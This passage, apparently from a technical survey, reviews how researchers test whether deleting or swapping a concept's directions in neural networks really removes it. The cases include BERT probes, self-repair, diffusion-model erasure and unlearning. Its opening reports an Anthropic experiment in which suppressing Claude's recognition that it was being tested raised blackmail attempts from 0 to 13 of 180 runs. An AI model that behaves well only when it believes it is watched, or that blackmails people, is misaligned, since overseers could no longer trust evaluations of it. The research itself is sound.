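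The Anthropic team chose 28 words and word fragments with this kind of meaning, including "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", and deleted their lens directions at every position in the middle layers. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. Claude called the scenario a test in its written reasoning in 71% of runs without the deletion and 3% with it. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. The team concluded that recognising the test was one cause of Claude's good behaviour, but not the only one, since the edited model usually still refused on ethical grounds.

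#### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questions this interpretation in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. The edit may only have steered Claude away from certain words, and whether a model writes that it is being tested strongly affects what it does next. He thinks removing the words from the output vocabulary might also have made Claude say much less often that it was being tested. But he expects some of the effect to be real, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

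There were about 52 such runs, 29% of 180. If not mentioning the test were enough to produce blackmail at the edited model's rate of 7%, about four of them should have contained an attempt. The probability of seeing none would be around 2% if the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent because they came from only six prompts. These runs may also differ in other ways. For example, Claude might not have mentioned the test because it found the ethical decision easy.

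The list of deleted words includes "testing" but not "test", although the unedited model typically opened its reasoning by calling the situation "clearly a test of my ethics". Blocking only the listed words would not have stopped Claude from writing that sentence. But the lens directions for "test" and "testing" probably overlap, so deleting "testing" may have suppressed "test" too.

One way to separate the two readings is to leave the activations alone and ban the words, including "test", from the output. If blackmail rose to 7%, word choice would be enough to explain the result. Another is to delete the directions only while the model processes the prompt, not while it generates the response. An increase in blackmail would then be harder to attribute to blocked words, although the edited prompt activations could still influence which words the model produces later.

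A stricter version would hold the written reasoning constant. The researcher would give the edited and unedited models the same text up to the decision, then compare the probabilities they assign to blackmail. Any difference would have to come from the activations, because the words are identical. The difference could still come from general damage to the model, so the researcher would also need to delete, for comparison, the directions of 28 equally active words that have nothing to do with tests.

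#### Answers that never name the concept

Word suppression is a less plausible explanation when the answer doesn't contain the concept's name. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude read a passage with lines of about 46 characters and had to give the first letter of the line length when written as a word. It answered "F", for "forty-six". When the researchers swapped the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties, it answered "S". Claude never had to write a number, so blocking number words would not explain the new answer. Across eleven passages, the answers reliably followed the swap.

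In another experiment, the team told Claude whether its last choice had made it happy or sad and asked it to choose A or B. The lens showed words like "repeat" or "switch" before the answer, and swapping those directions reversed the choice. Here too, the output was a single letter unrelated to the words whose directions had changed. This control works best for short answers, because a model that reasons at length before choosing A or B can still write the concept's name along the way.

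### What control erasures rule out

The usual control is to delete random directions, which tests whether any edit of the same rank (number of deleted directions) would do similar damage. This control undermined the INLP result for grammatical role in the BERT re-run.

Two edits of the same rank can still differ in size. In the five-number example, the squared length of every activation is 8. Deleting the first coordinate removes 4 of that, while deleting a random direction removes 1.6 on average. The targeted edit might have the larger effect only because it moves the activation further. A second control should therefore move the activation in a random direction by the same distance as the targeted edit.

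Neither kind of random control would show that the erased direction mixes number and tense. In an activation with 768 dimensions, a random direction has on average only 1/768 of its squared length along the tense coordinate, while the mixed direction has half. The random edit would leave tense almost unchanged, so the researcher would wrongly take the large difference between the two edits' effects as evidence that the model used number. A better control here is to delete only the suspected second feature and see whether that reproduces the effect.

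Comparing the edit with random changes doesn't rule out word suppression either. The Anthropic team asked several Claude models to describe their stream of consciousness while it deleted the ten most active lens directions at each position. The descriptions became much less experiential, but random changes of the same size had little effect, so the size of the edit can't explain the result. But before the edit, "thinking" ranked among the top ten lens words at 58% of the positions and layers examined, and random changes don't target such words. The method spared words the model was about to write, but not those it might write a few words later.

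#### The same edit on another model

A related control applies the same edit to a model that shouldn't depend on the deleted content. The Anthropic team trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted it, then tested it without interruptions on reports about software bugs that an agent had fabricated. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Deleting 176 lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. If the edit made models less honest regardless of training, the original model's score should have risen too.

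On a second benchmark, which used 63 directions, the trained model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.23. The original model's score also rose, from 0.38 to 0.48, so more than half of the trained model's increase could be a general effect of the edit.

#### Other concepts and other tasks

Measuring what happens to unrelated concepts is a more direct test for collateral damage. Haider and colleagues found the neurons that were most active for a category, such as sports news, and set them to zero in a late layer. They then measured how much the model's accuracy fell on that category and on the others in the dataset. They also tried setting a neuron to zero only when its value was within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the target category. The table shows the drops in accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B, in percentage points:

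| Dataset | Edit | Target category | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | Whole neurons | 93 | 66 |
| News topics | Limited range | 94 | 48 |
| Encyclopedia topics | Whole neurons | 99 | 91 |
| Encyclopedia topics | Limited range | 99 | 66 |

If the researchers had not measured the other categories, the near-total loss on the target would have looked like a successful erasure. Limiting the range reduced the damage to those categories without weakening the effect on the target, but the edit was still far from specific. It was much more specific in GPT-2, which the team had fine-tuned for the task. On news topics, the limited edit lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 85 points on the target and by 6 on the others.

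Researchers also check tasks that the erasure should leave untouched, but scores on some tasks change little even when the edit does a lot of damage. When Haider and colleagues set whole neurons to zero for the encyclopedia topics, Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 0.53 to 0.507. But its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to 12.2, and its accuracy on the other topics collapsed. MMLU alone would have made a very damaging edit look harmless. The best control tasks resemble the task under study in format and difficulty but don't require the concept.

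#### Partial suppression

To test whether the effect on the output depends on a drastic edit, one can weaken a concept without deleting everything associated with it. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, estimate the probability that the target concept produced each neuron's current value, then shrink the value by that proportion. A value 90% likely to come from the target keeps a tenth of its size, while one typical of other concepts barely changes.

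They compared this method with setting whole neurons to zero in Gemma-2-2B, a 2024 model, and scored each edit by subtracting the average drop on other concepts from the drop on the target. For parts of speech, partial suppression scored 0.224 on accuracy and raised perplexity by 0.57, while full deletion scored 0.115 and raised perplexity by 22.9. The more selective effect therefore didn't require heavy damage to the model.

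The researchers repeated the comparison with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. On news topics, with one autoencoder, partial and full suppression had almost identical accuracy scores, 0.601 and 0.602. When the score was based on the model's confidence instead, partial suppression scored 0.442 and full suppression 0.006. Full suppression had lowered confidence about equally for every topic, which the accuracy score did not show.

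Partial suppression can't correct a direction that mixes two concepts. If a researcher removes half of the activation's component along the number–tense direction, the third coordinate for a plural past-tense word falls from 1 to 0.25. The tense model's probability for the past tense then drops from 0.88 to 0.62, even though the model never used number. Partial suppression also leaves more of the concept in place, so an unchanged output is weaker evidence that the model doesn't depend on the concept.

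## When the output misleads about what remains inside

An edit can delete something the model was using without changing the output, because another copy or a later layer makes up for the loss. A researcher who looks only at the output would wrongly conclude that the model never used what the edit deleted. An edit can also remove a concept from the output while the model still holds it, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the concept is gone.

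### Two copies and one deletion

In the five-number activation h = (2Z, Z, S, A, AZ), the first two coordinates both encode grammatical number. Suppose a model's logit for the plural verb is 2·sign(h₁ + h₂), where sign(0) = 0.

| Edit | h₁ + h₂ | Probability of the right verb |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3Z | 0.88 |
| Delete the first coordinate | Z | 0.88 |
| Delete the second coordinate | 2Z | 0.88 |
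| Delete both | 0 | 0.50 |
| Give the first coordinate the opposite number's value | −Z | 0.12 |

Deleting both coordinates together has an effect, but deleting either one alone does not, so someone who tested them only one at a time might wrongly conclude that the model ignores both. The joint test also distinguishes this case from the earlier example of a dormant pathway, where neither the separate deletions nor the joint deletion had an effect.

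Swapping the first coordinate's value for its opposite also exposes that coordinate, because the two copies then disagree and the first outweighs the second. The same swap on the second coordinate has no effect for that reason, so a swap can miss the weaker copy.

In practice, it is hard to know what to delete together. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers, and far more pairs of directions, so a researcher needs a newly trained probe to narrow the search.

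### Later layers that compensate

Unlike in that model, later layers in trained language models also change their own output in response to an edit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

Each layer of such a model has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block. Both add their output to the activation, so the final activation is a sum. If the researcher holds the final normalisation fixed, they can easily compute each part's contribution to the top word's score, called its direct effect. A part's total effect is how much the score changes when the researcher replaces the part's output (here, with its output on other prompts) and lets the later parts recompute theirs.

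For most layers and prompts, the total effect was the smaller of the two, even though losing an early part should also harm the parts that rely on it. When the researchers knocked out attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading word's score, lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

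This model showed backup behaviour even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout had been an earlier explanation for such behaviour.

#### Backup or cancellation

A pair of toy models from the same paper shows that the two responses have different implications. In both models, the output is y = x + f. Normally x equals the input u, but the researcher sets x to zero.

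- **Backup:** f is 0 while x is intact and becomes u when x is missing. The output is u with or without the deletion.
- **Cancellation:** f is always −x. The output is 0 with or without the deletion.

Deleting x has no total effect in either model, even though the output depends on u in the backup model and the contribution of x never reaches the output in the second model. We can distinguish them by deleting f alone, which changes nothing in the backup model but raises the second model's output from 0 to u.

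Both occur in the Chinchilla model. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. Nearly all of the compensation there came from MLP blocks that had stopped suppressing the word. An unchanged score after a deletion at that depth is therefore weak evidence of a backup copy.

#### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, made a less drastic edit than knocking out a whole attention layer. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time, on general text, in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and deleting it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

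Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete over the whole body of text and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the correct word's score rose after the deletion.

Deleting a head can lower the correct word's score by less than the head's direct effect, partly because the final normalisation divides the activation by a number proportional to its length. Deleting a head usually shortens the activation, so the divisor shrinks and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct word scores 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the old divisor is 1.02 times the new one. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the old divisor were 1.06 times the new one, the score would rise to 10.07.

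Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation alone makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Normalisation's response also depends on what replaces the head's output. They looked at the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most. The normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they resampled the head's output and on all of them when they set it to zero.

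They also traced some of the repair to individual neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, deleting the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP block, made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons differ between prompts, so a researcher cannot identify them once and switch off the same ones for every prompt.

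When mapping which parts of a model matter for a task, even a large underestimate of their effects rarely changes the list, because a few parts matter so much more than the rest. Underestimates are a bigger problem for a claim that a concept plays no role, since that claim rests on an effect being near zero, and there is no constant by which to correct the estimate.

Holding later parts at their values from the unedited run removes the compensation. If the score falls only then, the deleted part was contributing and a later part made up for its loss. This wouldn't help with the sign model above, where the second copy was present all along and nothing changed in response to the edit.

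Neither study deleted a concept's direction. McGrath and colleagues say it is an open question whether models repair features as well as contributions to the score. The Anthropic experiment in which later layers wrote a swapped concept back into the lens coordinates suggests that models sometimes repair features too.

### Probing the layers after the edit

A probe at the edited layer cannot detect a concept that reappears in later layers. Elazar and colleagues therefore erased properties at one layer of BERT and measured how well a probe could find them at others. They arranged the results in grids, with removal layers as rows and probing layers as columns, and made separate sets for visible and masked words.

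Probing the same layer where the property was erased mostly repeats INLP's stopping rule, but probing a later layer tests whether the model has recovered the property. Good accuracy there means that the layers in between have made the property linearly readable again, either by rebuilding it from a nonlinear trace or by taking it from another position. The second route matters especially for a masked word, because the model has to infer that word's properties from its neighbours anyway.

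The grid complements an output test. An unchanged output is stronger evidence that the model does not rely on the property there if the property is also unreadable at every later layer. If the property is readable again two layers later, the output may have stayed the same only because the erasure did not last.

### When the influence has already moved

An edit can also come too late in the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how an edit's effect changes with its depth in image classifiers that rely on misleading cues. In one of their datasets, water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land, so a classifier can learn to identify the bird by its background.

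They paired each image with a copy that lacked the cue. At a chosen layer, they took the activations at the cue's location in the original image, replaced them with those from the cue-free copy, and let the classifier finish. Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect that this undoes:

W = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue)

Suppose the predicted class scores 5 with the cue and 3 without it. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 3.2, W is 0.9. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 4.8, W is 0.1.

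The second measure, locality, is the share of the total difference between the two sets of activations that still lies at the cue's location. In 80% to 89% of image–cue pairs, depending on the dataset and classifier, locality fell before withdrawability did. The cue's influence had started to spread, but replacing the activations at the original location could still undo most of it.

In later layers, the cue's influence could no longer be withdrawn by an edit at the place where the cue came in. In 86% to 93% of pairs, W dropped to 0.2 or below and stayed there for at least three consecutive layers, typically from about 60% of the way through the network. The paper calls this evidence lock-in. The term applies only to edits at the place where the cue came in, so an edit elsewhere might still work.

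Some lock-in is inevitable in the vision transformer they tested. This type of transformer normally takes its answer from a separate classification token, which the replacement never touches, so changing the image tokens after the last layer can have no effect. That doesn't explain why lock-in starts 60% of the way through the layers. They also trained a separate module to reconstruct cue-free activations. On the hardest group of images, its best correction before lock-in gave accuracy 6 to 9 percentage points higher than its best correction afterwards.

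Grammatical number in BERT also moves, from the noun's position to the verb's by the later layers. Deleting a concept at one late layer may therefore change nothing, even though the model used the concept at that position ten layers earlier. Repeating the deletion at each layer would reveal this, since deleting a concept the model never used has no effect at any layer.

### Ablation fails and steering works

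Neel Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia replicated the Jacobian lens on a current model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and got a null result that several of these explanations fit. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports that they noticed four Chinese tokens, with meanings such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence", ranking highly on ambiguous text. They suspected that the tokens reflect a step in which the model works out what kind of text it is reading.

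They tested this on puns, verse and prompts that hinted at wordplay, with two prompts of each kind and 50 responses per prompt. Ablating the four tokens' directions was "largely ineffective". Negative steering, which subtracts a chosen multiple of a vector regardless of how much of it the activation contains, worked better. Given the remark that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, the unedited model pointed out the pun, while the steered model praised the egg's nutritional value.

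One explanation is that the lens vectors capture only part of the concept. The sign model behaves this way. For a plural word, deleting the first coordinate subtracts 2 and leaves h₁ + h₂ at 1, so the answer doesn't change. Subtracting 4 along the same coordinate takes the sum to −1 and reverses the answer. On this view, the ablation failed because it removed too little of the concept, and steering worked because it pushed the coordinate far enough past zero to outweigh what remained.

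The concept may also have had copies at other positions. Steering at any single position did not work, which fits this explanation.

But steering could instead have damaged the model, because subtracting a larger multiple of an imperfect vector also subtracts more of whatever else is mixed into it. The team used the largest multiple at which each prompt's responses stayed coherent, and counted only coherent responses on the right topic. This rules out severe damage, but a model could still lose its ability to handle puns while writing fluently about eggs.

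The last possibility is that the ablation result is correct, and the tokens accompany confusion or follow from the disambiguation without helping it. The review allows for this and calls the results preliminary. The tokens were also especially prominent on these prompts.

A readout would help to decide. If a fresh probe could still tell ambiguous sentences from clear ones after the ablation, the removal was incomplete and the null result is weak evidence. The team could also delete a direction estimated without the lens, as the difference between average activations on ambiguous and clarified versions of the same sentences. If that stopped Qwen from identifying the pun, the most likely explanation for the original failure would be that the lens vectors had not fully removed the concept.

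### Avoidance and destruction

The opposite error is to conclude from a model's output that a concept has been erased when it remains inside. Suppose that, after editing, the logit for the plural verb is g·h₁, where g is a switch that is 0 on sentences like those in the researcher's test and 1 on all others. The model performs at chance on the test, but on other sentences it gives the right verb a probability of 0.88, and a probe recovers grammatical number perfectly on both.

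This problem is familiar from image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a text prompt, until an image appears. Several methods change the model's weights so that it no longer draws, for example, churches or paintings in Van Gogh's style. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways such a method might work. Avoidance interferes with the guidance, so the prompt "church" no longer produces churches, although the model could still draw one. Destruction makes images of churches unlikely under any guidance, and the model draws something similar instead.

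Both produce a church-free image for the prompt "church". The researchers therefore tried to bring the concept back by other means:

- They searched for inputs that would trigger it, for example by optimising a new text embedding.
- They supplied visual context, either a picture with a hole to fill or an image that the original model had begun.
- They added extra noise at each step, so that the process explored more possibilities.
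- In the published version, they trained a separate classifier to recognise the concept in unfinished images and used it to steer the generation.

The preprint also reports what the model generated in place of the erased concept as the erasure grew stronger. The tests covered seven erasure methods and 13 concepts. The table gives some of its results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, as the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. The last column covers concepts that should have survived, so higher is better there.

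| Erasure method | Prompt with the name | Optimised embedding | Image begun by the original model | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

When the prompt is the concept's name, all five methods appear to have erased the concept. But UCE and ESD-x, which edit the weights that connect the text to the image, fail almost every other test. The methods that did better on those tests damaged unrelated concepts more.

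These tests differ in how much information about the erased concept they supply. An optimised embedding can carry information about churches that the search put there, and an image begun by the original model may already contain the outline of a steeple. A classifier that recognises churches also supplies some of this information. Recovery in these cases shows what the model can do with help, much as a fresh probe shows what a newly trained readout can extract.

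Extra noise contains no information about churches, and the prompt stays the same, so recovering churches this way is better evidence that the model itself retained the concept. The researchers kept the best image from several attempts for every method, but gradient ascent and STEREO still scored under 3%. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the other two methods scored 22% and 31%.

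No single test was enough to show that a concept had been erased. A model edited with Task Vector resisted optimised embeddings meant to recover the concept, but it filled in recognisable parts of *The Starry Night* when given the rest of the painting. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept without removing it.

### Brief retraining

A common way to look for hidden knowledge in a language model is to train the edited model briefly on text about the concept and test it again. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) uses such a relearning test to argue that most erasure methods overlook the token embeddings, the vectors that represent words when they first enter the model. The methods it examines edit the MLP blocks.

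Their own method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings down into directions, each shared by a small group of tokens such as "Hogwarts" and "wand". It then subtracts the directions specific to the concept from the embeddings of the relevant tokens, at most 174 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers erased 18 concepts, from Harry Potter to the Second World War, and tested the model with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. Before erasure, Llama scored 84.4%.

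| Erasure method | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

RMU trains the model to produce random activations on text about the concept. SNMF, a method adapted for this study, deletes concept directions from the MLP weights. After erasure, models treated with RMU scored practically the same with and without the embedding edit, both at chance. After retraining, their scores differed by 23 points, a difference that more questions in the original format would not have revealed.

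If the retraining paragraphs contain the answers, some of the rise in score comes from the model learning them rather than recovering knowledge it still had. That would not explain why the same test raised one edited model to 35% and another to 76%. But a low score after retraining can also mislead. If the edit garbled the word "Hogwarts" as it enters the model, the model may struggle to connect new text, or a question, with facts that its MLP blocks still store.

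The limitations listed in the EMBER paper suggest that a concept may survive the edit. EMBER edits English tokens, so the concept may remain accessible in another language. In a model that uses the same vectors for input and output, someone could also copy the unedited output vectors back into the input. Asking the test questions in French would be an easy way to find out how much of the gain comes from destroying the concept.

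An even easier check is to change the question format. After RMU, Gemma-2-2B correctly answered only 7.3% of open-ended questions about the erased concept, down from 52.3%. It correctly answered 43.4% of multiple-choice versions of the questions, well above guessing. The model could often still select the right answer from a list, even though it rarely produced one itself.

### Which extra check exposes which error

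The follow-up depends on what the researcher suspects:

| Output after the edit | Suspicion | Extra check | Result that confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | A second copy survived | Find it with a fresh probe and delete both together | The output changes only after the joint deletion |
| Unchanged | Later layers compensated | Hold them at their unedited values | The score falls once they cannot respond |
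| Unchanged | Later layers rebuilt the concept | Probe the layers after the edit | The concept becomes readable again |
| Unchanged | The influence had already moved | Repeat the edit at earlier layers | The output changes there |
| Concept gone | The model avoids it | Change the wording, format or context | The concept returns |
| Concept gone | The weights still store it | Retrain briefly on text without the answers | Accuracy rises more than in a model that never learned the concept |

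The comparison in the last row is hard to make because it requires a similar model trained without the concept. Without one, a researcher can compare several erasure methods under the same retraining, as Suslik and colleagues did. This ranks the methods but does not show whether the best one removed the concept completely.

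## Studies that ran both kinds of check

Readouts and output effects are most informative when researchers measure both for the same edit. Canby, Davies and colleagues tested six ways of editing grammatical number in BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). They scored each edit with independent probes, then measured how it changed BERT's choice of verb.

### Completeness and selectivity

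The team took sentences from Wikipedia and masked the verb, as in "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock". The edits targeted the concept of the subject's number ("boy" is singular) and were meant to preserve the number of the distractor, a noun such as "keys" that comes just before the verb but isn't its subject. Every edit changed the activation at the masked position.

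The researchers used 40% of the sentences to train the probes that define the edits, another 40% to train validation probes, and the remaining 20% (about 305,000 sentences) for testing. They balanced the validation data so that the subject's number did not predict the distractor's, because otherwise a probe for one could have relied partly on the other. In the last layer, the validation probes identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the distractor's with 88.4%.

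The scores rely on total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|

The sum runs over the possible values of the concept. After a perfect removal, the validation probe should give all k values equal probability, so

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) · TV(prediction after the edit, equal probabilities)

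The factor k/(k − 1) makes completeness 0 when the probe is still certain of one value. For a concept with two values, if the probe gives "singular" a probability of 90% after the edit, its output is 0.4 away from an even split, so completeness is 0.2.

Four of the six methods swap singular for plural (or the reverse) instead of removing grammatical number. For a swap, completeness is the probability that the probe assigns to the new value after the edit. This equals 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the probe's prediction after the edit and certainty in the new value.

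Selectivity uses the probe for the distractor:

selectivity = 1 − TV(prediction before, prediction after) / m

Here m is the largest distance that any edit could produce from the starting prediction. If the probability that the distractor is plural falls from 80% to 60%, the distance is 0.2 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75.

Canby and colleagues combine completeness (C) and selectivity (S) into reliability, their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S). An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness near 0, so its reliability is close to 0, whereas an ordinary average of the two scores would be about 0.5.

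Selectivity covers only one other property, and about 83% of the test sentences have no distractor. An edit that destroyed tense or the verb's meaning could still score 1.

### Scores in BERT's last layer

INLP and RLACE are the two removal methods. AlterRep, one of the swaps, uses the same classifiers as INLP. It projects out their directions, then adds a component along each one, pointing towards the opposite grammatical number. The other three swaps train a small neural probe for number and use its gradient to push the activation towards the opposite number, limiting how far any coordinate can move.

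| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Swap | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Each row uses the strength at which the method was most reliable, which was 8 deleted directions for INLP and 33 for RLACE. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means the validation probe still gave its preferred answer an average probability of about 83%.

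The paper's discussion gives INLP's completeness as 0.3503, but its results table gives 0.3308. The table is probably right, because 0.3308 and the selectivity of 0.7792 produce the stated reliability of 0.4644, while 0.3503 would produce 0.4833.

INLP and RLACE were also the least reliable methods in nearly all earlier layers. The gradient-based swaps did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its earlier layers.

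### Scores and verb choice

Before any edit, BERT picked the correct verb form in 98.62% of the test sentences. For most methods, stronger edits were more reliable, mainly because completeness rose, and they reduced accuracy more. At most of the strengths tested, AlterRep made BERT pick the wrong form almost every time.

There were two exceptions to this relationship. The gradient-based swaps reduced accuracy most at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where completeness was almost perfect but selectivity had fallen sharply. Part of that extra loss could come from damage to other information. RLACE reduced accuracy by similar amounts at settings whose completeness and reliability were quite different.

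Comparisons between AlterRep's swaps and INLP's removals also favour AlterRep, because it would lower accuracy more even if both methods worked perfectly. A perfect swap makes BERT choose the wrong verb every time, lowering its accuracy by nearly 99 points. A perfect removal leaves BERT without the subject's number, so it should still be right about half the time, or 69.8% of the time if it always chooses the singular, because that share of the test subjects is singular. The trend within each method is better evidence that the scores measure something BERT uses.

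### Failed erasure or failed check

The same set of classifiers gave a completeness of 1.00 for a swap and 0.33 for a removal. Canby and colleagues point out that swapping number has a natural counterpart in language, since "boy" can become "boys". No English sentence has a subject without number, so a validation probe trained on real sentences has had no training on activations like the ones INLP produces, and its outputs for them may be arbitrary. They think this is a more likely cause of the low scores than any fault in INLP or RLACE.

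If they are right, completeness scores are low partly because the check fails. The five-number activation (2Z, Z, S, A, AZ) shows how either a failed erasure or a failed check can produce a low score.

Suppose an edit deletes only the first coordinate, and the validation probe's logit for "plural" is 2(h₁ + h₂). The second coordinate remains, so the logit is 2 for plural words and −2 for singular ones. The erasure has failed, because the probe still gives the right answer a probability of 0.88 and completeness is only 0.24.

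Now suppose an edit deletes the first, second and fifth coordinates, leaving (0, 0, S, A, 0), which contains no information about number. A different validation probe has learned a threshold, with a logit of 4 if h₁ is above 1 and −4 otherwise. It classifies every real word correctly, because h₁ is always 2 or −2. After the edit, h₁ is 0 for every word, so the probe assigns "singular" a probability of 0.98. Completeness is then 0.04, the lower of the two scores, even though the erasure is perfect.

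The probe's accuracy distinguishes these cases. It is 100% after the failed erasure and, if half the words are plural, 50% after the perfect one. Completeness can't distinguish them because it measures how confident the probe is, not whether its answers still depend on the word's original grammatical number.

The equal-probability target causes a smaller problem of the same kind. Canby and colleagues chose it because a validation probe is meant to measure what the model represents, not to predict the most likely label. But training doesn't make a probe assign equal probabilities when it has no information. A probe that instead assigned "singular" a probability of 69.8%, the share of subjects that are singular, would score only 0.60 after a perfect removal.

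#### A surviving copy

The gap between INLP and AlterRep can also arise without unusual activations. If the first coordinate in the failed erasure above is changed from 2Z to −2Z instead of deleted, the logit becomes 2(−2Z + Z) = −2Z, and the probe gives the new number a probability of 0.88. The same direction therefore scores 0.24 for removal and 0.88 for a swap. The second copy of number survives in both cases, but the swapped coordinate outweighs it.

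Guerner and colleagues found that a single direction in GPT-2 held only about half the information about verb number, yet changing the value along that direction usually changed the preferred verb.

Neither explanation easily fits AlterRep's best setting. Its strength was 0.1, which would leave each coordinate at a tenth of its original size if the classifier weights have length 1. Activations that close to the middle should be almost as unfamiliar to the probe as INLP's, and a push that small should not outweigh much of a surviving copy, but the probe gave the new number a probability of 1.00. If the weights are longer, the push would be larger and the result would not be puzzling.

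#### Evidence that could decide

Changing the type of validation probe gives a partial test. With linear validation probes, INLP and RLACE scored higher on completeness and lower on selectivity. Halfway between two activations, a linear probe's logit is the average of its logits at the two, so it can't jump to a confident answer in the gap as the threshold probe does. The higher completeness therefore fits the idea that the check with neural probes failed. It also fits Canby and colleagues' explanation that neural probes can use nonlinear traces of number that linear edits leave behind, which would mean that the erasure did fail.

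BERT's own predictions could partly settle whether grammatical number survived INLP. In the last layer, BERT predicts the masked word from that position's activation alone, so it can't get number from a copy at another position. If BERT's verb accuracy after INLP stayed well above what the rest of the activation could explain, number must have survived, even if the validation probe was flawed. A fall to chance would be less informative, because number might remain in a form that BERT's final step can't use.

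Low completeness alone therefore does not show that INLP left grammatical number in the activation. It is still a reason for caution about any output effect, because such unfamiliar activations could cause spoofing in BERT too.

### Swaps in two newer models

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied these scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) and Pythia-70M (2023). It compared AlterRep, FGSM and PGD with the paper's own method, HDMI, which finds its direction without a probe. HDMI moves the last-layer activation in the direction that most rapidly increases the model's score for the new verb minus its score for the original verb.

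On the Wikipedia agreement sentences, the results were:

| Model | Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-70M | HDMI | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-70M | AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
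| Pythia-70M | FGSM | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-70M | PGD | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

A second table in the paper gives different figures for PGD on Pythia (0.54, 0.41 and 0.47). They match the Llama row to four decimal places, so they are probably a copying error.

All four methods swap one value of a concept for another instead of removing the concept, so the study cannot show whether removal is as incomplete in these models as it appeared to be in BERT. A method's ranking in one model may not hold in another. AlterRep's selectivity was 0.72 in BERT but 0.32 in Pythia.

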